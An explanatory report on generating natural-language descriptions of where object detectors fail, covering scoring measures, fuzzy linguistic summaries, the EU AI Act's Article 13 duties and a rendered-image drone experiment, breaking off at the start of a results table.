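# Describing in natural language where an object detector fails

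## Object detectors, their errors, and why people want them described in words

An object detector is a machine-learning model that identifies and locates objects in an image. Search-and-rescue teams put detectors on robots, growers use them in automated harvesting, and developers of self-driving cars need them to find pedestrians. Developers normally summarize a detector's quality with a single score averaged over a large set of test images. This score is useful for ranking detectors but of little use for predicting whether a particular detector will miss a person at dusk or one seen from directly above.

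One remedy is to describe the test results in words, such as "many low-confidence detections at close range" or "the detector finds three people in ten when the camera points straight down". A program can produce these descriptions from the detector's outputs, the correct answers, and some record of the conditions in each image. It treats the detector as a *black box*, a model that people study only through its inputs and outputs because its internals are unavailable or unreadable.

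### What a detector puts out, and how to score it

The developer of a detector first chooses a list of target classes, and everything outside the list counts as background. If the list contains only "person" and "dog", the detector should ignore a tree or a frisbee. For each object it finds, the detector returns a rectangle around the object (the *bounding box*), a label from the list, and a *confidence* score for that label, normally between 0 and 1. The developer also sets a minimum confidence, and the detector discards every candidate below it. With a lower minimum, the detector reports more of the real objects but also makes more mistakes.

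Scoring the output requires correct answers, which means images on which someone has already drawn a tight box around every target object. A predicted box almost never matches the true box to the pixel, so evaluators need a measure of "near enough". The usual one is *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ area that they cover together

Suppose the true box around a standing person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, an area of 4,000 square pixels. The detector draws a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share a strip 30 pixels wide and 100 tall, or 3,000 square pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 square pixels, counting the shared strip only once, so the IoU is 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.6. If the detector's box moves another 10 pixels to the right, the shared area falls to 2,000, the joint area grows to 6,000, and the IoU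 drops to about 0.33, although the box still covers half of the true box. A box 80 pixels wide and 150 tall that contains the entire true box also has an IoU of about 0.33, since 4,000 ÷ 12,000 is the same ratio.

Evaluators typically require an IoU of at least 0.5, according to *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022), a study of why detectors overlook objects. A detection is correct (a *true positive*) if its label is right, its box overlaps the object enough, and no earlier detection has been matched to the same object. Any other detection is a *false alarm*, or false positive. A real object with no correct detection is a *missed object*, or false negative.

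Under these rules, the box with an IoU of 0.33 counts as two errors, a false alarm for the box and a miss for the person under it. But a drone operator who sees a box half covering someone will probably go and look, so for that operator the person is hardly missed. A description such as "misses many people at close range" can therefore mean either that no boxes appeared or that boxes appeared in the wrong position, and anyone relying on it needs to know which.

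Bolya and colleagues built a tool called TIDE that separates these cases using only the detector's outputs. As Miller and colleagues summarise it, TIDE sorts errors into six kinds:

- a well-placed box with the wrong label;
- a badly placed box with the right label;
- a box with both faults;
- a duplicate, meaning a second box on an object that the detector has already found;
- a box on plain background;
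- an object that the detector missed outright, with no wrong label or badly placed box to account for it.

The hardest errors to guard against in use are objects that the detector misses entirely. An operator can inspect a false alarm or distrust a box with a confidence of 0.3, but a miss produces no box or score. The operator can judge the risk of a miss only from conditions such as the drone's height, the light and the camera angle. Describing failures by their conditions is appealing largely because operators can often see those conditions even when they can't see the failure.

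### What an average leaves out

The standard summary score is *mean average precision*. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the minimum confidence raises recall and tends to reduce precision, so the two trace out a curve. The area under that curve is the average precision for one class of object, and mean average precision is the mean over all classes. The score pools all the images in the test set, whatever conditions they show.

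Recall alone is enough to show the problem with pooling. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people, and the camera is directly above 50 of them.

| View (invented figures) | People in the test set | People found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly overhead | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All other angles | 950 | 885 | 93% |
| All views together | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A customer who flies the drone much as the testers did will find roughly 90% of the people it passes, but one whose drone looks straight down at half of them will find about 62%. The 90% figure was accurate for the mix of views in the test set, but that mix may reflect which images the testers could get more than how anyone planned to use the drone.

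The average can also favour the wrong detector. A rival that found only 5 of the 50 people from overhead and 905 of the other 950 would have the higher average, at 91%. Breaking the average up by condition doesn't settle everything, because the rare condition has the least data. With 15 people found out of 50, a 95% confidence interval for the overhead rate runs from about 19% to 44%. The weakness is real on these figures, but 50 people are too few to establish its exact size.

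Other kinds of systems have the same problem. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, give the example of a medical diagnostic system that is right 95% of the time. If most of its errors fall on patients from one under-represented group, those patients will find it highly unreliable. With detectors, the test set may also contain hardly any images of the condition that matters. Miller and colleagues point out that the common benchmarks, which are public image collections used to compare detectors, do not always capture what robots meet in the field, such as poor lighting, motion blur and odd viewpoints. They conclude that a detector's behaviour on a benchmark does not reliably predict its behaviour in deployment.

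A *performance statement* says how well a model does under a named condition. An example is "The detector finds 30% of people seen from directly overhead." It combines a measured result (30% found) with a *condition*, which is a describable property of the image or the object, such as distance, camera angle, lighting, or how much of the object is hidden behind something else. Some methods express the result in words like "few" and "many" instead of a percentage. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, use the term "behavior descriptions" for a slightly broader class that also includes patterns such as an image-captioning system tending to describe mountain climbing as skiing.

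A performance statement, such as "the model finds few people in images taken from overhead", describes what the model does but doesn't explain why. The model may have been trained on too few overhead images, or a head and shoulders may provide too little information for it to detect a person.

### Who wants the sentences

An engineer improving a detector has to decide which images to collect next, and a list of the conditions where it does poorly narrows the choice. For instance, Alvey, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Linguistic Explanations of Black Box Deep Learning Detectors* that a drone's person detector did poorly near the overhead view and at close range, and they suspected that its training data held few or no close-up images. An engineer doing this work can put up with long sentences, like the research scientist Alvey and colleagues imagine, who wants only the truest statements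 about failures and does not mind if each one names several conditions.

An operator, unlike the engineer, usually has to decide quickly whether to accept or overrule what the detector reports. According to Cabrera and colleagues, people do this using a *mental model*, an internal picture of when the system tends to be right. A poor mental model can leave a person worse off than having no system at all. They cite clinicians who made more errors than usual after seeing incorrect AI predictions. An operator needs a sentence short enough to remember. Cabrera and colleagues say it should be simple, suggest what to do, and concern a failure that is common or serious, since people who see warnings constantly start to ignore them. The four-condition sentences in the engineer's list would not be simple enough. This report later covers experiments on whether operators do better with sentences that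 meet these criteria.

Buyers and regulators need to judge whether a detector suits a particular purpose. They can compare the conditions in the statements with those of the intended use. A detector that is weak from overhead may still be good enough for a camera on a lamp post looking down the street. They should also ask who chose the statements. Alvey and colleagues' second imagined user is a marketing designer who wants short statements about where the detector succeeds, and the same software produces them after a change of settings. A sales brochure could omit the overhead problem even if every sentence in it were true and supported by the test data. A buyer therefore needs to know the failures, or at least have an assurance that somebody looked for them.

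The last use involves no human reader. Alvey and colleagues propose a closed loop in which software would pass statements about failures to an image generator or a 3D rendering engine, which would produce new training images for the weak conditions. The developer would then retrain the detector, test it again and repeat the process. Their article presents the loop as a future goal, and they did not run it. The loop depends on the assumption that more images of a condition will fix the weakness, but Alvey and colleagues expect some scenes to stay hard whatever the training data, such as those in which the target barely stands out from its background. The statement alone doesn't show whether the cause is a shortage of images or a hard scene, so the developer would find out only by retraining the detector and testing it again.

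### Why not just fix the detector?

Developers who know that a detector fails on images taken from overhead may still have reason to describe the failure to users instead of simply repairing it. The first reason Cabrera and colleagues give, for AI systems in general, is that repairs are unpredictable. Developers cannot edit a neural network the way they edit a faulty line of code. They retrain it, and retraining it for one condition can change how it performs in others. Practitioners interviewed by Holstein and colleagues described fixing one problem only for the model to start failing in unrelated ways. Hopkins and Booth found practitioners who avoided or limited updates because they feared this.

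Fixing a detector can also be hard because new training images take time and money to collect, and the most helpful ones can be the hardest to get. Meanwhile, people are already using the current version, and a description of its faults lets them work around those faults while developers look for a fix. Descriptions keep some value even after the fix, because a new version changes the behaviour that users are used to. An operator who learned to distrust overhead views needs to know that the new version handles them, and what, if anything, got worse. A performance statement therefore applies to only one version of a detector, and developers need to rerun the tests after every update.

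Describing a detector's failure in words does not fix it. The detector that misses seven in ten people from overhead will still miss them after its makers document the problem. A warning helps only if the user can act on it, for example by filming at an angle or checking the images by eye. A crew searching a narrow ravine may have no view except the one from above. Publishing a known weakness can also be an easy way for the developer to shift responsibility for it to the user.

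The argument for fixing a detector with more training images, rather than describing its failures, is stronger where the missing images are easy to make. Alvey and colleagues produced their test scenes with a game engine. If such images also work for training, scarcity of data is a weaker excuse for leaving failures unfixed, at least in conditions that a rendering engine can reproduce. But engineers need the description either way, because they can't collect overhead images to fix an overhead problem until they know the problem exists. Whether users should get it too is still disputed. The case for telling them is strong when the detector is already in use, provided they have some way to act on the information. Cabrera and colleagues claim only that descriptions help users until the detector is fixed, and call them an intermediate solution.

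### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

European law gives some developers a further reason. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires instructions for use with every *high-risk* AI system, a legal category for uses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must give the level of accuracy against which the provider has tested the system, including the metrics, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. The instructions are meant to help the organisations deploying a system understand its strengths and limitations, according to *Recital 72* in the Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

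A sentence such as "finds 30% of people seen from directly overhead" is close to what the provision describes, because it gives an accuracy figure and a circumstance that affects it. The article does not require that form, though, and a provider could presumably comply with a table or a chart. It also does not specify how hard a provider must search for weak conditions. "Known" covers only what somebody has found, but "foreseeable" is broader, and a provider who never tested a drone's detector on overhead views would have trouble calling that circumstance unforeseeable.

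These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. In the recitals, the legislators explain that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had come late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

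Many detectors will fall outside the duty even then. For products, the duty depends largely on whether the detector is a *safety component*, which the Omnibus narrows to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A detector that stops a press when a hand comes near would qualify, but one that only counts parcels for efficiency would not. The Omnibus also moved machinery, such as the press, into a group of products that Article 13 does not bind directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

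If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider can therefore keep selling an older, unchanged detector to private customers without the instructions that Article 13 requires.

The Act does not cover AI that people market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). This exclusion matters for the field because some of its research is closely related to defence. Alvey and colleagues, for example, give automatic target recognition as an example of what their method can explain, and have also worked on detecting explosive hazards. A company that sold the same person detector to an army and to a civilian rescue service could not rely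 on the exclusion for the civilian sale.

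## How measured results are turned into sentences

A program can describe a detector's performance by filling in the blanks of a sentence template in every possible way and scoring each sentence by how well the test results support it. It shows the user only the few sentences with the highest scores. The program needs a table with one row per image, recording the conditions in the image and how well the detector did on it. The method came from database research and is about forty years old.

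### From personnel records to drones

*A new approach to the summarization of data* (Yager, 1982) proposed describing the contents of a database in sentences such as "most employees are young". Each sentence has a *truth value*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the records support it. The method uses Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy set theory, in which something can partly belong to a category, so a person of 35 can be young to degree 0.5. *A computational approach to fuzzy quantifiers in natural languages* (Zadeh, 1983) then gave rules for calculating with quantity words such as "most". The systems described below all use some version of these rules.

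In *On a Fuzzy Querying and Data Mining Interface*, Janusz Kacprzyk and Sławomir Zadrożny (2000) describe an add-in for the database program Microsoft Access that lets users search for "young" employees without fixing an age limit, and they propose extending it to find summaries as well. They argue that a manager may get more from "most of our customers are reliable" than from a sentence giving the percentage of customers who paid a certain part of their bills within ten days. But anyone can check the second sentence without first asking what "reliable" means, an advantage they don't dwell on.

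Kacprzyk and Zadrożny (2003) later connected these summaries with Zadeh's *protoform*, a sentence reduced to a template. "Most Swedes are tall" becomes "most As are Bs", and then "Q As are Bs", where Q stands for any quantity word. Other researchers used such templates to summarize sensor data from the homes of older people. Derek Anderson and James Keller, who wrote the drone study with two others, had used them in 2009 to describe video for detecting falls.

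Extending this to object detectors was a small step, because test results are themselves a database. Alvey and colleagues added a column for the detector's performance to the columns for distance, camera angle and sunlight, then searched for sentences that linked performance to those conditions. They had tried an earlier version of the method on a publicly available detector before turning to the drone.

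### Numbers for "close" and "many"

A program needs a numerical definition of "close" before it can use the word. With a strict limit of 20 metres, an image taken from 19.9 metres would be close and one from 20.1 metres would not, although the detector would perform almost the same on both. A *membership function* avoids this jump by giving the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a value fits a word. For example, "close" might have a membership of 1 up to 10 metres and then fall in a straight line to 0 at 30 metres. A person 15 metres away would have a membership of 0.75, and one 25 metres away would have a membership of 0.25.

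Many systems give each word a trapezoid-shaped membership function, defined by four numbers: the value *a* where membership starts to rise from 0, *b* where it reaches 1, *c* where it starts to fall, and *d* where it returns to 0.

membership of x = max( min( (x − a)/(b − a), 1, (d − x)/(d − c) ), 0 )

Wrede, Winands and Wilbik, in *Linguistic Summaries as Explanation Mechanism for Classification Problems*, use this shape to explain how a program sorts flowers and glass samples into types. On their scale from 0 to 1, "low" falls from full membership at 0.2 to none at 0.4, while "average" rises over the same range, so a value of 0.3 is half "low" and half "average". Alvey and colleagues instead chose triangles, which reach full membership at a single point, because they wanted a more decisive model.

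Quantity words have membership functions too, but their input is a share instead of a distance or an angle. In Kacprzyk and Zadrożny's version, "most" has membership 0 for shares up to 30% and 1 for shares of 80% or more. In between, the membership is 0.6 less than twice the share, so half of a group counts as "most" of it to degree 0.4.

### The parts of a sentence

Alvey and colleagues use the template "Q R Ys are P", whose letters stand for four parts:

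- Q is the *quantifier*, a quantity word such as "few", "some" or "many".
- R is the *qualifier*, which in their version describes the detector's performance, for example "low confidence".
- Y stands for the items in the dataset, here images or the detections in them.
- P is the *summarizer*, which lists one or more conditions, for example "close range" or "close range and low sun".

Filling in the blanks gives "many low-confidence detections are at close range", which the software prints without the verb. The performance column can hold any measure, and the choice affects what the sentence means. In their plots, Alvey and colleagues use the label "confidence" for the detector's confidence multiplied by the IoU, the overlap between the predicted and the true box. A high-confidence detection with a badly placed box therefore gets a low score. A user who took "low confidence" literally would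 expect the detector to have reported low confidence in such cases, and it might not have.

### Calculating the truth value

Each of the ten images below shows one person, and the figures are invented. The score measures how well the detector did, from 0 to 1. "Close" has the membership function described above. The membership of "low" is 1 for scores up to 0.2 and falls to 0 at 0.6. The last column gives the smaller of the two memberships, because an image supports a sentence using both words only as far as it fits the worse-fitting one.

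| Image | Distance | From overhead? | Score | Close | Low | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m | yes | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 m | yes | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 m | no | 0.40 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 m | no | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 20 m | no | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 m | no | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 60 m | yes | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 90 m | no | 0.30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
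| 9 | 100 m | no | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 110 m | no | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 4 | 6 | 3 |

To find the truth value of "many low-confidence detections at close range", the program divides the total for "both" by the total for "close". The result, 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, is the share of the close images on which the detector scored low, with borderline images counting in part. The program then looks up how well 0.75 fits the word "many". If "many" has the function that Kacprzyk and Zadrożny give for "most", the truth value is 2 × 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.9. In symbols, with μ for a membership and Σ for a sum over all images:

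T = μ_Q( Σ min(μ_R, μ_P) ÷ Σ μ_P )

If P names several conditions, μ_P is the smallest of their memberships.

The truth value of a sentence measures how well its quantifier, such as "most", fits the share being described. Wrede and colleagues scored "almost all flowers with long petal width are Iris Virginica" at 0.73, and the same sentence with "most" at 1, though by their definitions both sentences describe the same share, about 94%. "Most" scores higher only because it is a weaker claim, and "quite some", the weakest phrase on their list, would also have scored 1. A program that ranked sentences by truth value alone would therefore not favor the stronger wording.

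Adding up memberships could also make a sentence about close range true mainly because of images that nobody would call close. With the function used here, an image from 28 metres has a membership degree of 0.1 in "close", so ten such images weigh as much as one image from 5 metres.

### Focus, complexity and relevance

The truth of a sentence does not depend on how many images support it. Alvey and colleagues imagine a set of 10,000 test images in which only one has a low camera elevation angle, and the detector is confident on that one. "Many high confidence detections at low elevation angles" is then true because of a single image.

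They guard against this with *focus*, a measure of how much of the dataset supports the sentence. For each image, the program takes the smaller of the two memberships, puts it through the function for the quantity word, and averages the results over all N images:

F = (1/N) Σ μ_Q( min(μ_R, μ_P) )

In the table, the four images that support the sentence have values of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The function for "many" turns these into 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4, so the focus is 2.8 ÷ 10 = 0.28.

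The quantity word doesn't really belong in this formula, because "many" describes a share of a group and the program applies it to one image at a time. This does little harm with "many", but "few" should have its highest membership at or near zero, so images that do not fit the sentence at all would raise its focus. With one low-angle image in 10,000, "few high-confidence detections at low elevation angles" would get a focus of almost 1, although the test contains almost no evidence about low angles. A safer measure is what Kacprzyk and Zadrożny call *support*, the fraction of all records that fit every part of the sentence.

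Both measures are shares of the test set, so they are a poor guide to statistical certainty. In the earlier example of a detector that misses 35 of 50 people from overhead, about 3.5% of the 1,000 people in the test set support the sentence about overhead views, and the confidence interval is about 25 percentage points wide. If the test set were ten times larger with the same mix, the interval would shrink to about 8 points, but the focus would still be 3.5%. The focus is also low for any condition that is rare in the test set, and some of those conditions may be dangerous.

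*Complexity* is the number of conditions that the sentence names, divided by the number it could name, which is K:

C = conditions named ÷ K

Alvey and colleagues penalize complexity because a long sentence takes up more of the reader's working memory. A sentence that names two of five available conditions has a complexity of 0.4. The measure treats all conditions alike, though an operator will find "close" easier to remember than "sun from the front right".

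The last measure, *operational relevance*, comes from the user and not from the data. The user gives every word a weight from 0 to 1, and a sentence gets the lowest weight among its words. For example, someone who mostly flies at middling heights might give "low", "medium", "high" and "very high" altitude the weights 0.2, 1, 0.8 and 0.1. Any sentence about very high altitude then has a relevance of at most 0.1, however important its other words are. Alvey and colleagues write the rule as:

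O = min( w_Q, (1/N) Σ min(w_R, w_P) )

Here w_P is the lowest weight among the conditions. The weights are the same for every image, so averaging over images has no effect and O is the smallest of w_Q, w_R and w_P. A weight of 0 on "high confidence" removes every sentence about the detector's successes. Adjusting the weights this way lets the same software serve both an engineer looking for faults and a marketing designer looking for selling points.

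### One score for the ranking

The program combines the four measures into a single score, V:

V = O · T · [1 + w_F · F + w_C · (1 − C)] / (1 + w_F + w_C)

Relevance and truth multiply the rest of the score, so an irrelevant or false sentence scores 0. The bracket, divided by the sum of the weights, is a weighted average of 1, the focus and the simplicity (1 − C). The user sets w_F and w_C according to how much broad support and short sentences matter. If both are 0, the score is relevance times truth.

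These weights can affect which sentence ranks first. The table compares three sentences about the ten images. Distance and camera angle are the only available conditions, and every word has full relevance. The sentence without a condition covers all ten images, and the longest one is based only on images 1 and 2. Alvey and colleagues first rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 across all candidate sentences, but this small example omits that step.

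| Sentence | T | F | 1 − C | V, both weights 0 | V, both weights 1 | V, both weights 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many low-confidence detections | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | **0.50** |
| Many low-confidence detections at close range | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.90 | **0.53** | 0.43 |
| Many low-confidence detections at close range from overhead | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | **1.00** | 0.40 | 0.23 |

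Each setting ranks a different sentence first. Depending on the setting, a user who saw only that sentence would learn about a narrow fault, a broader one, or merely that the detector often does badly.

The caption to Alvey and colleagues' list of statements about successes gives both weights as 1. The formula does not reproduce the printed scores with those weights, but with both set to 3 it reproduces all ten to within rounding. With the caption's weights, a three-condition sentence listed fifth would rank above the two-condition sentence listed first. The weights therefore affect which statement a reader sees first, though not whether any statement is true.

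Wilbik and Kacprzyk had earlier used a combined score in *On the evaluation of the linguistic summarization of temporally focused time series*. They used Yager's measure of informativeness, which combines truth, focus and specificity. Wilbik (2010) also describes a simpler approach that starts with only truth and focus, because these two usually reduce the number of candidate sentences. Setting a minimum for each measure prevents a high value on one from making up for a low value on another, which can happen with a weighted score. In Alvey and colleagues' formula, for example, a sentence with almost no support still keeps a good part of its score if it is short and true.

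### Counting the possible sentences

Ranking matters because the number of candidates grows quickly. The program can mention each condition with any one of its words or leave the condition out. A condition with three words therefore offers four choices. With J_Q quantity words, J_R words for performance and J_k words for condition k, the number of possible sentences is:

J_Q · J_R · ∏ (J_k + 1)

The sign ∏ means that the brackets for all the conditions are multiplied together. For three quantity words, three performance words and three conditions with three words each, this gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 576 sentences. With four of each kind of word and five conditions, it gives 4 × 4 × 5⁵ = 50,000. Alvey and colleagues give both totals. The total for their drone test is unclear because their table gives a count of five words each for the camera's and the sun's compass directions but lists six.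 Each pairing of a quantity word with a performance word has 2,880 possible sets of conditions if five is right, or 3,920 if six is.

Alvey and colleagues store each sentence as a short list of whole numbers, one per column of the table, with 0 for any column the sentence does not mention. The list [2, 1, 0, 0, 3, 0] stands for medium confidence, low altitude and a high sun. The program generates and scores every possible list, which a computer can do easily.

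A more serious problem is that a large search finds some true sentences by luck. Suppose a detector scores low on 40% of images, whatever the conditions. If only five images fit some set of conditions, the chance that it scores low on all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Among 2,000 sets of conditions of that size, about 20 would yield a sentence that is true of all five images but describes a weakness the detector doesn't have. A ranking by truth alone would put those sentences at the top. Giving weight to focus and simplicity pushes them down, but a more reliable check would be to test the top-ranked sentences on a second set of images not used in the search.

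Database researchers also have ways to avoid scoring every candidate. Kacprzyk and Zadrożny show that a summary of this kind corresponds to an *association rule*, an if-then pattern such as "if a customer buys these items, they also buy that one". Standard programs for finding such rules, such as Apriori, skip combinations with too little support. If too few images are both close and from overhead, adding a third condition such as low sun can't increase the number, so the program can skip the longer combinations without counting their images.

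Even a shorter list can contain many versions of the same finding. Wrede, Winands and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explainable Linguistic Summaries*, suggest keeping only the most general and the most specific sentences that pass a minimum truth value, because all the others lie between them. They proposed this as a plan and did not test it. An operator would probably need only the most general sentences.

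### A share of what?

In the worked example, the program divided by the number of close images. Dividing by the number of low-confidence images would have given a different answer, as the following invented test of 1,000 images shows.

| | Low confidence | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not close | 320 | 580 | 900 |
| All images | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The detector scores low on 80 of the 100 close images (80%), but those 80 make up only 20% of its 400 low scores. If "many" is defined by Kacprzyk and Zadrożny's function for "most", the first share gives a truth value of 1 (completely true) and the second gives 0 (completely false). The same wording can therefore get either value, depending on whether the share is taken of the close images or of the low scores.

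The usual formula divides by the total for R. Kacprzyk and Zadrożny define it this way, as do Wrede and colleagues. In "most young employees earn a low salary", R is "young", so the formula gives the share of young employees whose salary is low. For "many low-confidence detections are at close range", R is "low-confidence" and the formula gives 20%. Alvey and colleagues' published equation instead divides by the total for P, here "at close range", which gives 80%.

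Their results indicate that this is not a misprint. In their list, the sentence "many high confidence far standoff distances low camera elevation angle detections" has a truth value of 0.782, and adding a third condition, a view from the front left, raises it to 0.952. An extra condition can never increase the number of images that fit the whole sentence, so if the program had divided by the total for high confidence, which stays the same, the truth value could not have risen. The denominator must therefore have shrunk, as the total for P does when the conditions get stricter. In effect, Alvey and colleagues perform the standard calculation for a different sentence, "many close-range detections have low confidence", with the roles of R and P exchanged.

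For most purposes, the share of close images that get low scores is more useful than the share of low scores that come from close images. An operator about to fly close to someone needs to know how often the detector does badly at close range, which here is 80% of the time. This figure also doesn't depend on how many close images the testers included. If they had used 200 close images instead of 100 and the detector had done equally badly on them, it would have stayed at 80%, but close images would have made up a third of all low scores instead of a fifth. In a simulation, the tester decides how many images to generate at each distance, and this choice largely determines the second share.

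The 20% still matters to an engineer with a limited budget, because fixing the weakness at close range would remove at most 80 of the 400 low scores, provided that the test images resemble those the detector will process in use. The other 320 come from greater distances, where low scores are less frequent but there are more images.

English grammar gives the reader little help in choosing between the two meanings. "Many low-confidence detections at close range" has no verb to separate the group from the claim about it. It could even mean only that there are a lot of such detections, whatever the proportion. A full sentence may be ambiguous too. The logician Dag Westerståhl pointed out in 1985 that people accept "many Scandinavians have won the Nobel Prize in literature" because 14 of the 81 winners up to then were Scandinavian, although hardly any Scandinavians have won it. The sentence is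 grammatically about Scandinavians, but people judge it by the share of winners who are Scandinavian. Romero's *Conservativity of many* expresses this reading as the number of Scandinavian winners divided by the number of all winners. Linguists still disagree about how the reading works. *The many readings of many* describes one account in which the share of Scandinavians who have won also matters, and another in which it doesn't.

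Alvey and colleagues did not test which meaning people take from their sentences, but a different template would make the test unnecessary. For summaries of data over time, Kacprzyk and Zadrożny (2014) give the form "Among all R segments, Q are P", as in "among all short segments almost all are quickly decreasing". The detector's sentence would become "among close-range images, many have low confidence", which makes clear which group is meant. Describing classifiers involves a similar choice. Wrede and colleagues describe one template that starts from an item's features and another that starts from its class, and note that researchers have tried only the first, which seemed more intuitive.

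Naming the group still leaves out the comparison with other images. The detector scores low on 80% of close images and on about 36% of the rest, so distance clearly matters here. If it scored low on 80% of the rest too, the sentence about close range would still be true, but an operator who backed away from the target would gain nothing. None of the four measures compares a condition with its absence. A sentence such as "among close-range images 80% have low confidence, against 36% elsewhere" would add the comparison in a few words.

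### Who decides what "close" means

Someone has to draw the membership functions before the program can score anything. According to Wrede and colleagues' 2023 paper, developers had until then mostly asked experts in the field and prospective users, which takes time and can produce definitions that are hard to reconcile. Kacprzyk and Zadrożny's software keeps a dictionary of terms to which users can add their own, so that a summary uses words its reader has already defined and tried out. Alvey and colleagues drew their own functions, which other users can replace.

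Redrawing a function can change the result even when the detector's output stays the same. Suppose the person running the ten-image test redefines "close" as anything up to 20 metres, fading to nothing at 40. Images 4 and 5 now count in full. The share of low scores among close images falls from 75% to 65%, and the truth value of the sentence about close range falls from 0.9 to 0.7. With both weights at 1, that sentence's combined score drops from 0.53 to 0.43, so the sentence with no condition ranks first and the user no longer sees a warning about distance.

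Quantity words are just as flexible. Wrede and colleagues give "many" and "most" much steeper functions than Kacprzyk and Zadrożny give "most", and the same share can get very different truth values:

| Share | "Most" (Kacprzyk and Zadrożny) | "Many" (Wrede and colleagues) | "Most" (Wrede and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 62% | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
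| 85% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a share of 80%, "most" is fully true under one definition and fully false under the other, though both are acceptable English. A supplier using the stricter definition could therefore truthfully report that statements like "most close-range images have low confidence" do not apply to a detector that has low confidence on four out of five close-range images.

Wrede and colleagues (2023) describe the effect of the choice of membership function as relatively limited. The study they cite for this, by Jain, Jiang and Keller, concerned the *shape* of the functions, such as whether a slope is straight or curved. That is compatible with the figures above, where the large changes come from moving the point at which a word begins to apply. Anyone checking a summary should therefore ask about those boundaries first.

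In their study of flowers and glass samples, Wrede and colleagues interviewed nine people with a background in AI and deliberately gave them the quantity words in order of strength without defining them numerically. Some said they could not be sure they understood the words as intended, and this lowered their trust in the sentences. The sample was small and everyone in it knew the field, but a drone operator would have no better way to guess where "many" begins.

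The same 2023 paper proposes fitting the functions to each user, or letting a user ask for more detail about a sentence. Personal definitions would suit a single operator, but two people on a team could receive different warnings about the same detector. For a shared document, it would be simpler to print the boundary and the measured share next to the words, as in "at close range (full weight up to 10 m, none beyond 30 m), many detections have low confidence (75%)". This loses some of the brevity that Yager's successors wanted from words, but a reader who disagrees with the definition of "many" can still use the number.

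## Tests in which the conditions of every image are known

Programs that describe a detector's failures need to know the conditions of each image, such as the camera angle or the height of the sun, which ordinary photo collections seldom record. Researchers have therefore rendered test images in game engines, where they set each condition themselves, or used footage from cars and drones that logged their own position. Both approaches can produce true descriptions of where a detector fails, but it is harder to establish whether those are its worst failures and whether failures found in rendered images also occur in photographs.

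### The drone experiment

Alvey and colleagues took a person detector whose training images were real photographs from low-flying drones, and tested it on images that they rendered in Unreal Engine 5.1, a game engine. The scene was a nearly empty desert with one person in it. A virtual drone photographed the person from points on a hemisphere, under combinations of these conditions:

- 4 characters (a light-skinned man and woman, a dark-skinned man and woman);
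- 10 distances;
- 11 compass directions of the camera, relative to the person;
- 3 camera elevation angles;
- 6 compass directions of the sun;
- 3 heights of the sun.

The combinations make 23,760 images in total. In ordinary footage, certain conditions tend to occur together, for example because a crew flies only at certain hours. In this grid, each distance occurs equally often with each sun angle, so the sun angle can't explain a difference between close and distant images. However, all four characters stood on the same patch of desert, and a result from there may not hold for a person in a wood or a car park. Alvey and colleagues kept the scene simple to limit the number of variables.

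They plotted the detector's performance, measured as confidence multiplied by IoU, against each condition separately. The detector did best at about 53 metres. Performance fell at longer distances, as expected when a person covers fewer pixels, but it fell faster at shorter distances, where the person covers more. The camera's elevation had the largest effect, with good results at low angles and a sharp fall near the overhead view. The side from which the camera saw the person made some difference, either because the training images showed some sides more often or because some are harder to recognise. The sun changed the brightness and shadows but seemed to have a negligible effect on the detector.

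The plots don't cover the characters, and neither does the program's list of conditions, so the program could not have produced a sentence about skin colour or sex. The example detections in the article all show the light-skinned man. Adding a column for the character to the table would have let the program check whether detection differed between characters. A provider covered by Article 13, which requires information about performance on specific groups where appropriate, would probably want that column.

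### Ten true sentences for an engineer

Alvey and colleagues then ran the program for their two imagined users. For User A, the research scientist looking for failures, they gave full relevance to "many" and "low confidence" and set the weights for focus and simplicity to 0, so the program ranked relevant sentences by truth alone. Five of the top ten sentences are reworded below, and each begins "many low-confidence detections". Simplicity is the share of available conditions that a sentence leaves out.

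| Rank | Conditions | Truth | Focus | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
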